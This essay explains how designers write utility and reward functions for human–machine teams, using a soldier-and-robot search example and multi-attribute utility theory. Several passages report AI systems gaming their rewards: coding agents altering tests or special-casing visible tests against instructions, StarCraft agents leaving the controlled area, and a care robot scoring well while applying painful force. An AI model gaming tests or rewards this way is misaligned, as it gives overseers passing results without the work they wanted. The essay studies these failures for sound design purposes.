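# Designing utility functions that align machines with people in human–machine teams

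## What it means to align a machine teammate through its utility

A human–machine team is at least one person and one machine whose actions jointly determine the result of a task, such as a programmer working with a coding agent or a soldier taking advice from a robot. The machine chooses its actions using a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. People either write this function or train the machine until it behaves as if it followed one. Aligning the machine through its utility means choosing the function so that when the machine acts to increase its utility, it also brings about what the people concerned want.

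A machine's utility can easily differ from what its human teammate wants. Developers often train coding agents (language models that edit software by themselves) by running tests on the finished code and rewarding the agent when the tests pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways for an agent to get that reward without doing the work. It can retrieve the original fix from the project's records, alter the tests, or write code that fits only the tests it can see. In each case the tests pass, but the programmer may not get the sound software they wanted.

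Explicit instructions don't reliably control a machine's behavior, and a single remark about what counts as success can lead it to ignore them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), AI agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed this test or report the test, but their instructions forbade writing code to pass it. Among agents working alone, 7% broke this rule. When such agents also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 broke it.

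### The parts of a team's utility

The parts are easier to see in a team that makes a single choice at each step. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) had people play a soldier who searches a town for gunmen, one site at a time. Before each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and a recommender robot advises whether to use a second, armoured robot for protection. Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who goes in without it loses 5 points of health if a gunman is there. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses the same kind of mission and states the team's aim as limiting both the damage to the human and the time the mission takes.

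That aim is the team objective in words. The team objective itself is a function that states how good an outcome is for the team as a whole, and it also needs to specify how many seconds a point of health is worth. Suppose the soldier would spend ten seconds to save one point, but the robot's designer set the figure at four. At a site with a 50% chance of a gunman, going in unprotected loses 2.5 points of health on average. To the soldier, that loss is worth 25 seconds, more than the 15 seconds the armour takes, so the armour is the right choice. In the robot's function, the same loss is worth only 10 seconds, so the robot advises going in without armour, even though it has assessed the threat correctly and made no arithmetic error. By the soldier's figure, the armour is worth using when the chance of a threat is above 30%, but by the designer's figure it is worth using only above 75%. At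 sites between those two thresholds, the robot gives advice that the soldier would consider bad.

The function with the four in it is the machine utility, the function that a machine in the team maximises, whatever the team objective is. The ten and the four are weights, which set how much one thing counts against another. Because the search goes site by site, the robot's utility also arrives in steps. A utility that arrives in steps is a reward function, and a learning or planning machine tries to accumulate reward over the whole task.

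Learning a teammate's preferences and adopting them are separate design decisions, so a robot that learns the soldier's weights may not plan with them. Bhat and Shi built a robot that estimates these weights from the soldier's choices, but it uses the estimate only to predict the soldier's behaviour and still plans with its own weights.

The soldier is a principal, a person on whose behalf a machine acts. The word comes from economics, where a principal such as an employer sets incentives for an agent such as an employee. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) use the idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* to ask when a machine with imperfectly aligned values is still worth delegating to. Stakeholders are the wider group of people whose interests the team's result affects, whether or not they are on the team. The people who live in the town are stakeholders in the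 search, but a utility function based only on time and one soldier's health leaves them out.

### Values, goals and preferences

Writers on alignment usually speak of human values, but they often give the machine something narrower. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found the terms values, goals and preferences used interchangeably. They propose distinguishing the three. Values are the most general and abstract, and people use them to form goals and to judge possibilities. A goal is a value applied to a particular setting. Preferences are priorities between options and outcomes, and they rest on goals and values. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, adopt the same hierarchy for their questionnaire on how aligned users find a machine. They add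 from psychology that values hold across situations and differ in importance from person to person.

In the town search, a soldier might value life, have the goal of getting through this mission unhurt, and prefer armour to no armour at a 50% site. Inferring the value and goal from the preference is harder, because another soldier may make the same choice only to stay fit for tomorrow's mission.

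Hegemann and colleagues give a good example of why past preferences are not enough to align a machine teammate. A digital assistant is answering a lecturer's email when a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The lecturer values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal. The lecturer would have said yes, because in a case this severe, care for the student matters more to them than consistency. The assistant had an accurate record of the lecturer's past preferences, but that record did not contain the ranking of values that produced them.

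A utility function captures preferences most directly because it expresses them as numbers, giving outcome A a higher number than outcome B if a person prefers A. If someone can rank any two outcomes in a finite set, and the rankings never run in a circle, a designer can always find numbers that reproduce the ranking. There is no comparable procedure for a value such as "care". Someone must first decide what care means in this inbox or this town, and then how much of other goals may be given up for it.

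Some critics doubt that the conversion can be done without loss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss much of the meaning of human values, and that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values have no common scale. A soldier might refuse to say how many seconds a point of health is worth, but the robot's function needs a number, so the designer would have to supply one. Most of the field still relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues, cited by Hegemann and colleagues, reviewed 94 papers and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described values. Using preferences this way is a defensible engineering shortcut because choices can be observed, but it fails, as the email assistant did, in situations that the recorded choices do not cover.

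### Three translations in which alignment can be lost

What stakeholders care about is translated into a team objective, then into the machine's utility, and finally into its behaviour.

Turning stakeholders' interests into a team objective requires someone to decide whose interests count and how much. The townspeople are left out at this step, before anyone writes code. McKinlay and colleagues found that the literature concentrates on two groups of stakeholders, developers and users. An objective can also become outdated. McKinlay and colleagues describe a social media user who at first wants entertainment, which the recommender system supplies, but later wants to spend less time clicking and protect their mental health. The system still pursues the old objective. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue more generally against treating values as static and singular. Better optimisation doesn't correct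 mistakes like these, and probably makes them worse.

Even when the team objective is right, it may be useless as a machine utility, because a machine cannot learn from a success it never reaches. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machines surprising their makers, several of which involve this problem. In the dungeon game NetHack, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface, but learning agents do this so rarely that a reward for it alone teaches them nothing. Designers commonly use the game's score instead. Although everyone involved in a 2021 competition knew the real objective, this substitute led many high-scoring agents to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there.

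A StarCraft project in the same collection lost alignment in two places. One was between the team's objective and the machines' utility. The researchers were training groups of machine-controlled units to fight together, and rewarded them for damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields. The agents learned to hold off, let the shields recover and shoot them down again, because they could earn no further reward for damaging a dead enemy.

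In early runs without the damage reward, the score rose and the researchers assumed the agents were learning to win. When they watched a battle, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought. A reward for winning states the objective fairly well, so here alignment was lost between the machine's utility and its behaviour. Something similar happened to a program that learned the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The program found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing, which didn't work in the real game.

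Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The StarCraft researchers changed the simulator, but if they had instead penalized the agents for leaving the area, the same episode would count as a faulty reward. Still, knowing roughly where a loss arises helps a designer decide what to fix, because interviewing more townspeople will not repair a flaw in a simulator, and a new reward function will not account for a stakeholder whom nobody consulted.

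### Where the idea came from

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who uses a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with this warning and a textbook example of a vacuum robot. If the robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, its best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

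In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer, writing at NASA, studied systems of many machines, such as a constellation of satellites or the routers of a network. They assumed that a "world utility" rating the whole system was given, that there was little or no central control, and that each machine learned from a private utility. They wanted to choose the private utilities so that machines good at pursuing them would also raise the world utility. Most sciences work out what a system will do from the rules its parts follow, whereas Wolpert and Tumer wanted to work out the rules from the desired result. Their line of work led to difference utilities, which credit a machine with the change its own action makes to the world utility. In the terms used above, they dealt with the step from team objective to machine utility and took everything before it as given.

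In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) applied the economists' principal–agent problem, in which a principal must motivate an agent with different aims, to one person and one machine. They added a difficulty that employers seldom face to the same degree, which is that the user and the machine do not represent the problem in the same terms. The machine can sense and do only a limited set of things. A passenger may care whether a ride feels safe, while the car's controller measures speed and distance. Shapiro and Shachter asked what conditions must hold for the user to trust such a machine, and proved that a designer can always meet them.

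According to McKinlay and colleagues, publication on value alignment began in earnest around 2015. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning followed a year later and addressed the case where a designer cannot write down the human's reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning could already infer such a function by watching a person act, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it unchanged. First, a robot that copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning would get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot silently watches is not teaching it very well; the person could explain things, and the robot could ask questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore posed the problem as a game, of a type now called an assistance game, in which human and robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows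 what it is.

They also drew a somewhat questionable contrast with economics. An employee has desires of their own, whereas a machine, they argued, goes wrong only for lack of information, because people who could characterise the correct reward function could simply program it in. This explains the vacuum robot's behaviour but not that of the StarCraft agents, which left the field even though their reward was sound.

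### What changes when a person is on the team

When a machine works alone, the result depends on the machine and its surroundings. The recommender robot only gives advice, so the result depends on whether the soldier accepts it. At the 50% site, good advice saves the equivalent of ten seconds (25 minus 15) if it is followed by a soldier who would otherwise have gone in unprotected, and nothing if it is ignored. Even a robot whose utility exactly matches the team objective therefore needs some forecast of how its teammate will respond. Some earlier work on helpful machines treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues go further and reject this approach because, unlike the environment, a person who will benefit from a robot's help has a reason to teach it.

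The designer also cannot write the person's utility. Wolpert and Tumer remark that the designer of a system of artificial agents controls each agent's whole "psychology", while a regulator of human markets can only add incentives to the desires people already have. The designer of a mixed team can set the machine's utility but can only offer the person incentives.

People's expectations and values also keep changing in response to what a machine does. "Coadaptive value alignment", a proposal in *Peter Stone's Selected Publications*, the publication list of a University of Texas computer scientist, starts from this observation. A machine built on this plan might notice a drop in trust and give up some speed to repair it. The plan also has the machine deliberately influence how the person sees it, which is riskier. A teammate can become content because the machine improved or because it lowered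 their expectations, and measuring contentment doesn't show which happened.

Designers must also decide whose wishes the team objective should represent. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has one human, whose reward function is correct by definition. Bhat and Shi dropped that assumption by giving participants only a broad idea of the mission's aims and letting them choose their own weights, so there was no true reward function for the robot to discover. When McKinlay and colleagues searched the literature in November 2023, they found that most papers aligned two parties, and they were surprised by how little work there was on aligning several utility functions.

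They add that a machine almost certainly acts as a proxy for some other person or group. The four seconds per point in the robot's utility function may be deliberate. A commander with six more towns to search could have asked for that figure, and replacing it with the soldier's ten would align the robot with the soldier at the commander's expense.

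## Writing the team's goal as an objective function

In the town search, the soldier would spend ten seconds to save a point of health, and the robot's designer put the figure at four. Somebody has to obtain figures like these and decide whether it makes sense to add health to time at all. Long before robots advised soldiers, decision analysts worked on both problems for choices such as where to build an airport. Panchal's Purdue University lecture slides, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, present the standard treatment from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

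### From a list of concerns to a set of weights

The designer begins by listing attributes, the measurable aspects of an outcome that somebody cares about. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. The world outside includes pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars and the climate. The town search has used only two attributes so far.

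Each attribute then needs a measure. Health points and time are easy to measure, but a passenger's comfort can't be measured directly, so an engineer might record how sharply the car accelerates and brakes. A measure can improve while the thing it stands for gets worse. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement means that the automation switched off or the safety driver took over. Taking over often prevents a collision, as Knox and colleagues point out, so a driver who is slow to take over can improve this figure while making collisions more frequent.

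The measures also need scales, because a weight can't be interpreted without knowing the units. Suppose the weights on health and time must sum to one. If the designer counts health in points and time in seconds, the soldier's rate of ten seconds per point gives health a weight of 0.91. If the designer instead divides the 5 points a gunman takes into ten units of health, and the 15 seconds the armour takes into ten units of time, the same rate gives health a weight of 0.77. Asking people how important health is compared with time, without saying how much of each, therefore doesn't produce a usable weight.

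Questions about trade-offs are more useful when they include specific amounts. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give the example of people accepting a slightly longer trip to an airport if the site leaves more room for the airport to expand. The analyst varies one amount until the person has no preference between the options, then derives the weight from that point. Keeney, in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, observed that people usually weigh such trade-offs informally, even when environmental damage affects several groups with very different preferences.

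Some requirements should never be traded for gains elsewhere, and the designer can take these out of the sum and treat them as rules. The machine first discards every action that breaks a rule, then picks the best of what remains. Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, cite an early example from 2009, the "ethical governor". This was a proposed component for weapons systems that could overrule a choice of target that violated a rule.

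Rules about risk are harder to write than rules about targets. A rule that the soldier must face no chance of harm rules out every action, because even standing in the street carries some risk. A rule against going in unprotected when the chance of a gunman is above 80% is workable, but choosing 80% still means trading off health against time.

### The search task in numbers

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* includes a simulated version of the search with rounder numbers. Meeting a gunman without armour costs 10 units of health, deploying the armour costs 10 units of time, and nothing else costs anything. The reward at each site is

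reward = −w × (health loss) − (1 − w) × (time loss)

where w is the weight on health, between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that a gunman is inside. Going in without armour has an expected loss of 10wp. Using the armour has a certain loss of 10(1 − w). Armour is therefore the right choice when wp is greater than 1 − w, which rearranges to

w > 1/(1 + p)

| Chance of a threat (p) | Armour is right when w is above |
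|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |

The designer can also use the formula to find a soldier's w in two ways. The first is to tell the soldier that a gunman is certainly inside and ask the longest they would wait for armour rather than go in without it. A soldier who answers 20 units of time has a w of two thirds, since 10 × 2/3 equals 20 × 1/3. The second is to fix the delay at 10 units and ask how likely a gunman must be before the soldier would wait for the armour. A soldier with a w of two thirds should answer 50%.

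If the same soldier answers 30%, the inconsistency between the two answers is more useful to the designer than either number, and averaging them would hide it. The soldier may mind the second ten units of delay much more than the first ten, in which case time needs a curved scale. Or the soldier may not treat a 30% chance of an injury as 30% as bad as a certain injury.

Small errors in w can reverse the robot's advice. Suppose p is 0.7 at a site, the soldier's w is 0.60 and the robot's is 0.57. Wearing armour loses 4.0 under the soldier's w and going without it loses 4.2, so the soldier wants armour. Under the robot's w, wearing armour loses 4.3 and going without it loses just under 4.0, so the robot advises against it.

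The wrong advice leaves the soldier only 0.2 units worse off, because someone so close to the threshold barely cares which way the decision goes. If the soldier's w were 0.80, the same advice would leave them 3.6 units worse off, eighteen times as much. Designers should probably worry less about the second decimal place of a weight than about a large error, or a small one repeated at every site of a long mission.

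Better information also makes the weight matter less. In the simulation, every site starts with the same chance of a threat, 0.3 in some runs and 0.7 in others, but the drone's scan tends to move the estimate towards 0.1 or 0.9. At either of those values, everyone with a w between 0.53 and 0.91 would choose the same action. A team that cannot settle its weights may therefore gain more from a better drone than from another round of questions.

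### When the attributes may be added together

A designer who uses a weighted sum assumes that the value of saving a second doesn't depend on how the rest of the mission is going. Decision analysts have turned this assumption into conditions that the designer can test by asking questions.

For outcomes that are certain, the main condition for using a sum is mutual preferential independence. This means that when outcomes differ only in some group of attributes, the person's ranking of them must not depend on the levels of the other attributes, whichever group is chosen. The condition fails if, for example, the designer adds the townspeople's safety to health and time, and a second is worth more health when someone is bleeding in the next house. With three or more attributes and some technical assumptions, the condition is enough to justify a sum. With only two, it rules out very little, and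 the analyst has to check directly that the trade-offs are consistent with a sum.

Machines in teams mostly face uncertain outcomes, for which a weighted sum requires a stricter condition called additive independence. Suppose one coin toss leaves a soldier both hurt and late on heads, and neither on tails. A second toss leaves the soldier hurt but on time on heads, and unhurt but late on tails. Each toss carries a 50% chance of injury and a 50% chance of delay, so any weighted sum scores them equally. A soldier who especially wants to avoid being hurt and late at the same time would much prefer the second toss, so a weighted sum misrepresents that soldier's preferences.

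*Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced a weaker condition that allows for this soldier. Health is utility independent of time if the person's choices among gambles on health stay the same whatever the time, as long as the time is fixed. When this holds in both directions, the utility takes the form

U = a·u(health) + b·u(time) + c·u(health)·u(time)

and the weighted sum is the special case where c is zero. The extra term costs the designer one more question. If being hurt alone loses 6, being late alone loses 4 and both together lose 12, the first coin toss loses 6 on average and the second loses 5, which matches what the soldier said.

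The extra term makes no difference at a single site in the search. Armour always prevents the injury and going without it never causes delay, so the soldier is never both hurt and late. The term starts to matter when losses accumulate over the whole mission. It is fairly common for a sum that works for one decision to be wrong for a sequence of decisions, which is what designers of reward functions work with.

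### What no set of weights can express

Suppose a commander has three plans for a whole mission. Heavy use of armour loses 10 units of time and no health, no armour loses 10 units of health and no time, and a mixed plan loses 6 of each. With a weight of w on health and 1 − w on time, the mixed plan always scores a loss of 6, while the better of the other two never loses more than 5. No value of w gives the mixed plan the lowest loss, even if the commander wants that plan because the soldier must be fit tomorrow and the town must be clear by dark.

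Tossing a coin between the extremes loses 5 of each on average, which beats the mixed plan on both counts. A defender of weighted sums would therefore recommend the coin toss, and would be right over a hundred missions if only the averages matter. But in this one mission, the commander would end up with one of the extremes, which they wanted to avoid.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. A soldier may cope with losing health up to some point and then be unable to walk, so a wound that is minor at the first site can be disastrous at the eighth. A reward that depends only on the current step, which researchers call Markovian, is the same for both wounds unless the designer adds the soldier's remaining health to the description of each step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers this kind of difficulty in multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks and "modal" tasks, which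 concern what could happen as well as what does. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* uses simple site-by-site losses, so its model would need to change to include a limit on total injury.

The main alternative is a vector utility, which keeps a separate number for each attribute instead of merging them in advance. The robot would predict each plan's health loss and time loss and discard any plan that another plan beats on both. It could then apply a rule the commander chooses, such as picking the plan whose larger loss is smallest, which selects the mixed plan. The commander can also change the rule mid-mission, and the robot's predictions remain valid.

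Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue for this approach in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to David Silver and colleagues. Silver's group had written that a single reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. They are partly right, because the robot must eventually make one recommendation, and if its choices among finished missions are consistent, some single number per mission will reproduce them. But that number needn't be a weighted sum, and computing it early discards information that the commander might want later.

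Vectors also suit people who cannot or will not say exactly how much of one goal they would trade for another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests vector-valued or interval-valued utilities for them, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose the soldier will say only that w lies between 0.55 and 0.70. The armour is right for every weight in that range at a site where p is 0.9, and wrong for every weight where p is 0.3. Where p is 0.7, the answer depends on the exact weight, so the robot should show the soldier the two losses and let the soldier choose. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes have no advice to give, which could happen at the worst moments.

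### Attributes that designers leave out

A machine is indifferent to any attribute its objective function leaves out. This is often harmless when the machine is weak. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine keeps optimising such a function.

In their model, the person cares about L attributes, and the machine's function includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but every attribute uses up limited resources, so past a certain point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a floor. The first result is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the function ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the function, and score higher, so the process would not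 yet have settled.

The second theorem shows that the machine will push the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that one of the missing attributes has a low enough lower bound. This holds for every incomplete function exactly when the set of achievable states above any given utility is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The typical reason is diminishing returns, since the thousandth unit of something brings little benefit but still takes resources from everything else.

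Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four amounts may sum to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, in the machine's objective. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes, and every pair eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

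The best ranking has 5 units of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss is therefore limited to about 5.9 units, whereas the unlimited loss in the theorem depends on the minimum allowed for each attribute being very low.

The theorem also depends on the missing attribute competing with the others for resources, and on the machine having enough power to reallocate them. A logistics system that can move food, fuel and medicine around the town has a great deal of scope to create shortages in the town, while a robot that can only say "armour" or "no armour" has little. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore groups the theorem with work on limiting how hard a machine may optimise.

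*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports experiments that trained increasingly capable agents on faulty rewards. Past a certain level of capability, some agents abruptly changed their behaviour and the true reward fell sharply. A designer who tests a weak version of a machine may therefore see only early gains like those in the ranking example.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the machine hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. They admit this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The second is to keep updating the function. At each stage, the person includes the attributes that matter most at the moment, relative to the resources they require, and replaces the function before the machine has moved far.

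They prove that this second remedy helps if the machine is slow enough for the person to keep up and never wastes resources. If it may waste them, the only safe move is to switch it off at once. The remedy also assumes that the person can still change the function, which depends on the machine's behaviour as much as on the schedule.

Shapiro and Shachter's proof that a designer can always meet the conditions for trust seems to suggest the opposite. The example of the car that measures only speed and distance shows why their result is plausible. The designer works out how safe the passenger can expect to feel at each combination of speed and distance, and gives the car that expectation as its utility. The car then serves the passenger's feeling of safety, even though it cannot represent that feeling.

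The construction works only if speed and distance capture every effect the car has on the passenger's sense of safety. If the car also picks the route, and one route goes through a street that frightens the passenger, the designer must either give the car a measure of the route or not let it choose. Most of the apparent conflict between the two papers is resolved because Shapiro and Shachter allow the designer to create the right conditions, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what happens when there are attributes the designer cannot account for. The designer would also have to estimate the expectation for passengers' feelings from data on a limited number of rides.

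The people who state an objective may also be mistaken about the machine. *Goal Alignment* (2023) argues that research has concentrated on how awkward reward functions are to write, which is only one of many reasons users misstate what they want. A soldier who believes the armour takes five seconds might tell the robot to use it whenever the chance of a gunman is above 10%. That instruction would suit the soldier's values if the belief were true, but if the armour takes fifteen seconds, the robot would follow the instruction exactly and the mission would run late. Asking the soldier more questions about the objective's weights would not reveal the mistake, because the weights are correct.

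*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation, but economists stopped expecting such contracts decades ago. Drafters cannot think of everything, more drafting costs money, and courts cannot enforce terms they cannot verify. Reward designers likewise overlook situations, run out of time, and want things that no known method can teach a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

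Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party thinks it requires delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, although the contract doesn't mention hurricanes or rot. Law and custom fill these gaps for people, but a machine has only its objective function. They would like researchers to build machines that can draw on law and custom as people do.

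Contracts can also be incomplete on purpose, because the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. This fits the advice to keep changing the function, and it suggests that a designer should decide in advance who may change it and when.

### How designers go wrong in practice

The theory does not establish how often competent people write bad functions. In 2021 Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications that had trained self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. For nine of them, they could compare the score for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the score for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher score. This can happen when the reward for progress over the first half of the trip outweighs the penalty for the collision.

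Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash under each function before driving scored worse than staying parked. Suppose a successful trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0 and a trip that ends in a crash earns −10. Driving then breaks even with staying parked at ten successes per crash, which on a one-kilometre route means a collision roughly every ten kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, the break-even crash rate was about 2,000 times their estimate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. The comparison isn't fair for one of the nine, which came from a racing game.

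Designers have a reason to penalise collisions lightly, because too heavy a penalty teaches a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues argue that the true function should reflect the real tolerance for risk, and that a separate, temporary term can soften the penalty while the car learns. They found no such separation in most of the publications. Thirteen of the 19 rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as results. One team admitted that its car never took the best line around a track because it was rewarded for staying in the middle.

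All eight teams that explained their methods wrote their function as a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or attributes until they liked the result. None described asking anyone a trade-off question.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) followed this up by studying people in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 practitioners to write a reward function for a small grid world where an animal must spend as much time as possible not hungry. The animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

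In this simple world, 53% of participants wrote functions whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts. One participant ranked the four combinations sensibly, giving 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for both, and 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty. The best plan under these numbers is to stand at the water drinking forever, because 0.3 at every step adds up to more than a long walk to the food would earn. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way about how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how reward accumulates, although the machine maximises the total.

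A designer could easily make the same mistake in the town search. If the robot gets a small reward for every minute the soldier is safe, it can increase its reward by recommending that the soldier wait outside.

Trial and error also fits a function to the learning method the designer happened to use. Of 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had discarded another that did much better with a different method. Booth and colleagues studied only one task, and their "experts" included advanced undergraduates who had taken a course, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to professional teams, though the driving study suggests that the design habits will.

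More recent work has tried to help the designers or replace them. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander so that it would land as an expert wanted. All of them could see how their weights scored pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw a number showing how well those scores agreed with the expert's choices. Landers trained on those six people's functions reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others.

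With so few people, the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the unaided group's result is striking because its members had advanced degrees, used reinforcement learning in their work, and had adjusted their weights about 50 times on average. The group with the extra figure needed 44 adjustments, so the help improved the functions without making the job much shorter.

Language models can now write a reward as computer code, train a machine on it and revise the code based on the results. These rewards typically score far above human-written ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. Most of the rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly change the coefficients.

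High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. In one simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. In another set of tasks, nine trained humanoids scored at least 75% on the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the authors, but few people would dispute that a robot flailing across the floor moves unnaturally.

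The care robot is an example of a missing attribute. It did well on a score that did not adequately account for the force on the patient's arm, but poorly on a separate reward meant to reflect patients' preferences. Automating the search for weights makes it easier to find a function that scores well, so the choice of what the score includes matters more.

### Whether values belong in the function at all

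Hunt and colleagues doubt that anyone can write social values such as justice or freedom into a machine. They separate values from goals and legal principles. In their example, a team of people and robots has the goal of defusing a bomb. A legal principle might require that nobody dies. A social value might favour defusing the bomb even if someone dies, provided that this saves many others. They think people and robots can align on goals and on principles, because a goal is an explicit aim and an action either complies with a principle or doesn't. In their view, values depend too much on context for anyone to state them clearly enough for a machine to judge an action by them. They therefore think values should stay with the people in the team and those who oversee it.

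This argument about fixed weights is persuasive. A w of 0.60 that suited the search in the morning may be wrong by noon if the team learns that a gunman is holding a hostage. The independence conditions fail in cases like this.

But a machine can act on a weight even if nobody writes one down. If the robot recommends armour at a 60% chance of a gunman and not at 50%, its advice implies a w between 0.63 and 0.67, even if nobody intended it. If the weight is explicit, the soldier can at least object to it. Hunt and colleagues could fairly answer that a rate of exchange between one soldier's health and some minutes is a priority among goals, and far from a theory of justice.

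Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, take the opposite view, that society should write ethical utility functions explicitly, with help from psychology and neuroscience. They agree that moral judgement varies with context, so they include context in the function. It scores an action together with the situations before and after it, from the standpoint of a particular person in a particular state of mind. A function that scored only outcomes would miss distinctions that people care about, and an attacker could exploit this by constructing cases that it scores wrongly. Society would update the functions at regular intervals, much as it holds elections.

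Regular updates partly answer the complaint about context, though an annual revision wouldn't help with the hostage. The larger difficulty is how much judgement is required. Aliman and Kester concede that having people rate every possible transition would not scale, and they propose approximations. Their proposal shows that a utility function can contain more than outcomes, but it is far from a procedure that a designer could follow now.

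*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts learned reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to put the competing considerations on one scale. For a general assistant, it favors norms that suit the assistant's role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Health and time in the town search can probably go on one scale, as a weighted sum, since soldiers and commanders already trade one for the other. The lives of the townspeople probably can't, and a designer could handle them with rules that no gain in time can override.

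The robot could estimate the chance of a threat and the losses under each option, the law could supply the constraints, and the commander could set w before each mission and change it when a hostage turns up. This keeps the value judgement with a person, as Hunt and colleagues want. But with the next site fifteen seconds away, the commander must notice mid-mission that the situation has changed.

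## Counting the human's effort and reliance on the machine

So far the team objective in the town search has not included the soldier's effort. A soldier who doubts the robot can study the drone's pictures before going in, which takes time and concentration. A team objective that counts this effort can favour a machine that performs worse on its own.

Suppose the robot predicts whether a gunman is inside each site. A correct prediction earns the team 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The soldier never misreads the pictures, but studying each site's pictures takes half a point off the team's score. Robot A would get 84 of 100 sites right by itself. Its confidence is high at 40 sites, where it is always right, and low at the other 60, where it would get 44 right. If the soldier accepts the high-confidence predictions and studies the pictures for the other 60 sites, the team earns 40 + 30 = 70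 points.

Robot B would call only 79 sites correctly. It is sure about 60 sites and right about 59 of them, but at the other 40 it does no better than chance. With the same soldier, its team earns 58 + 20 = 78 points. Robot B is the better teammate because most of its mistakes are at sites the soldier was going to look at anyway.

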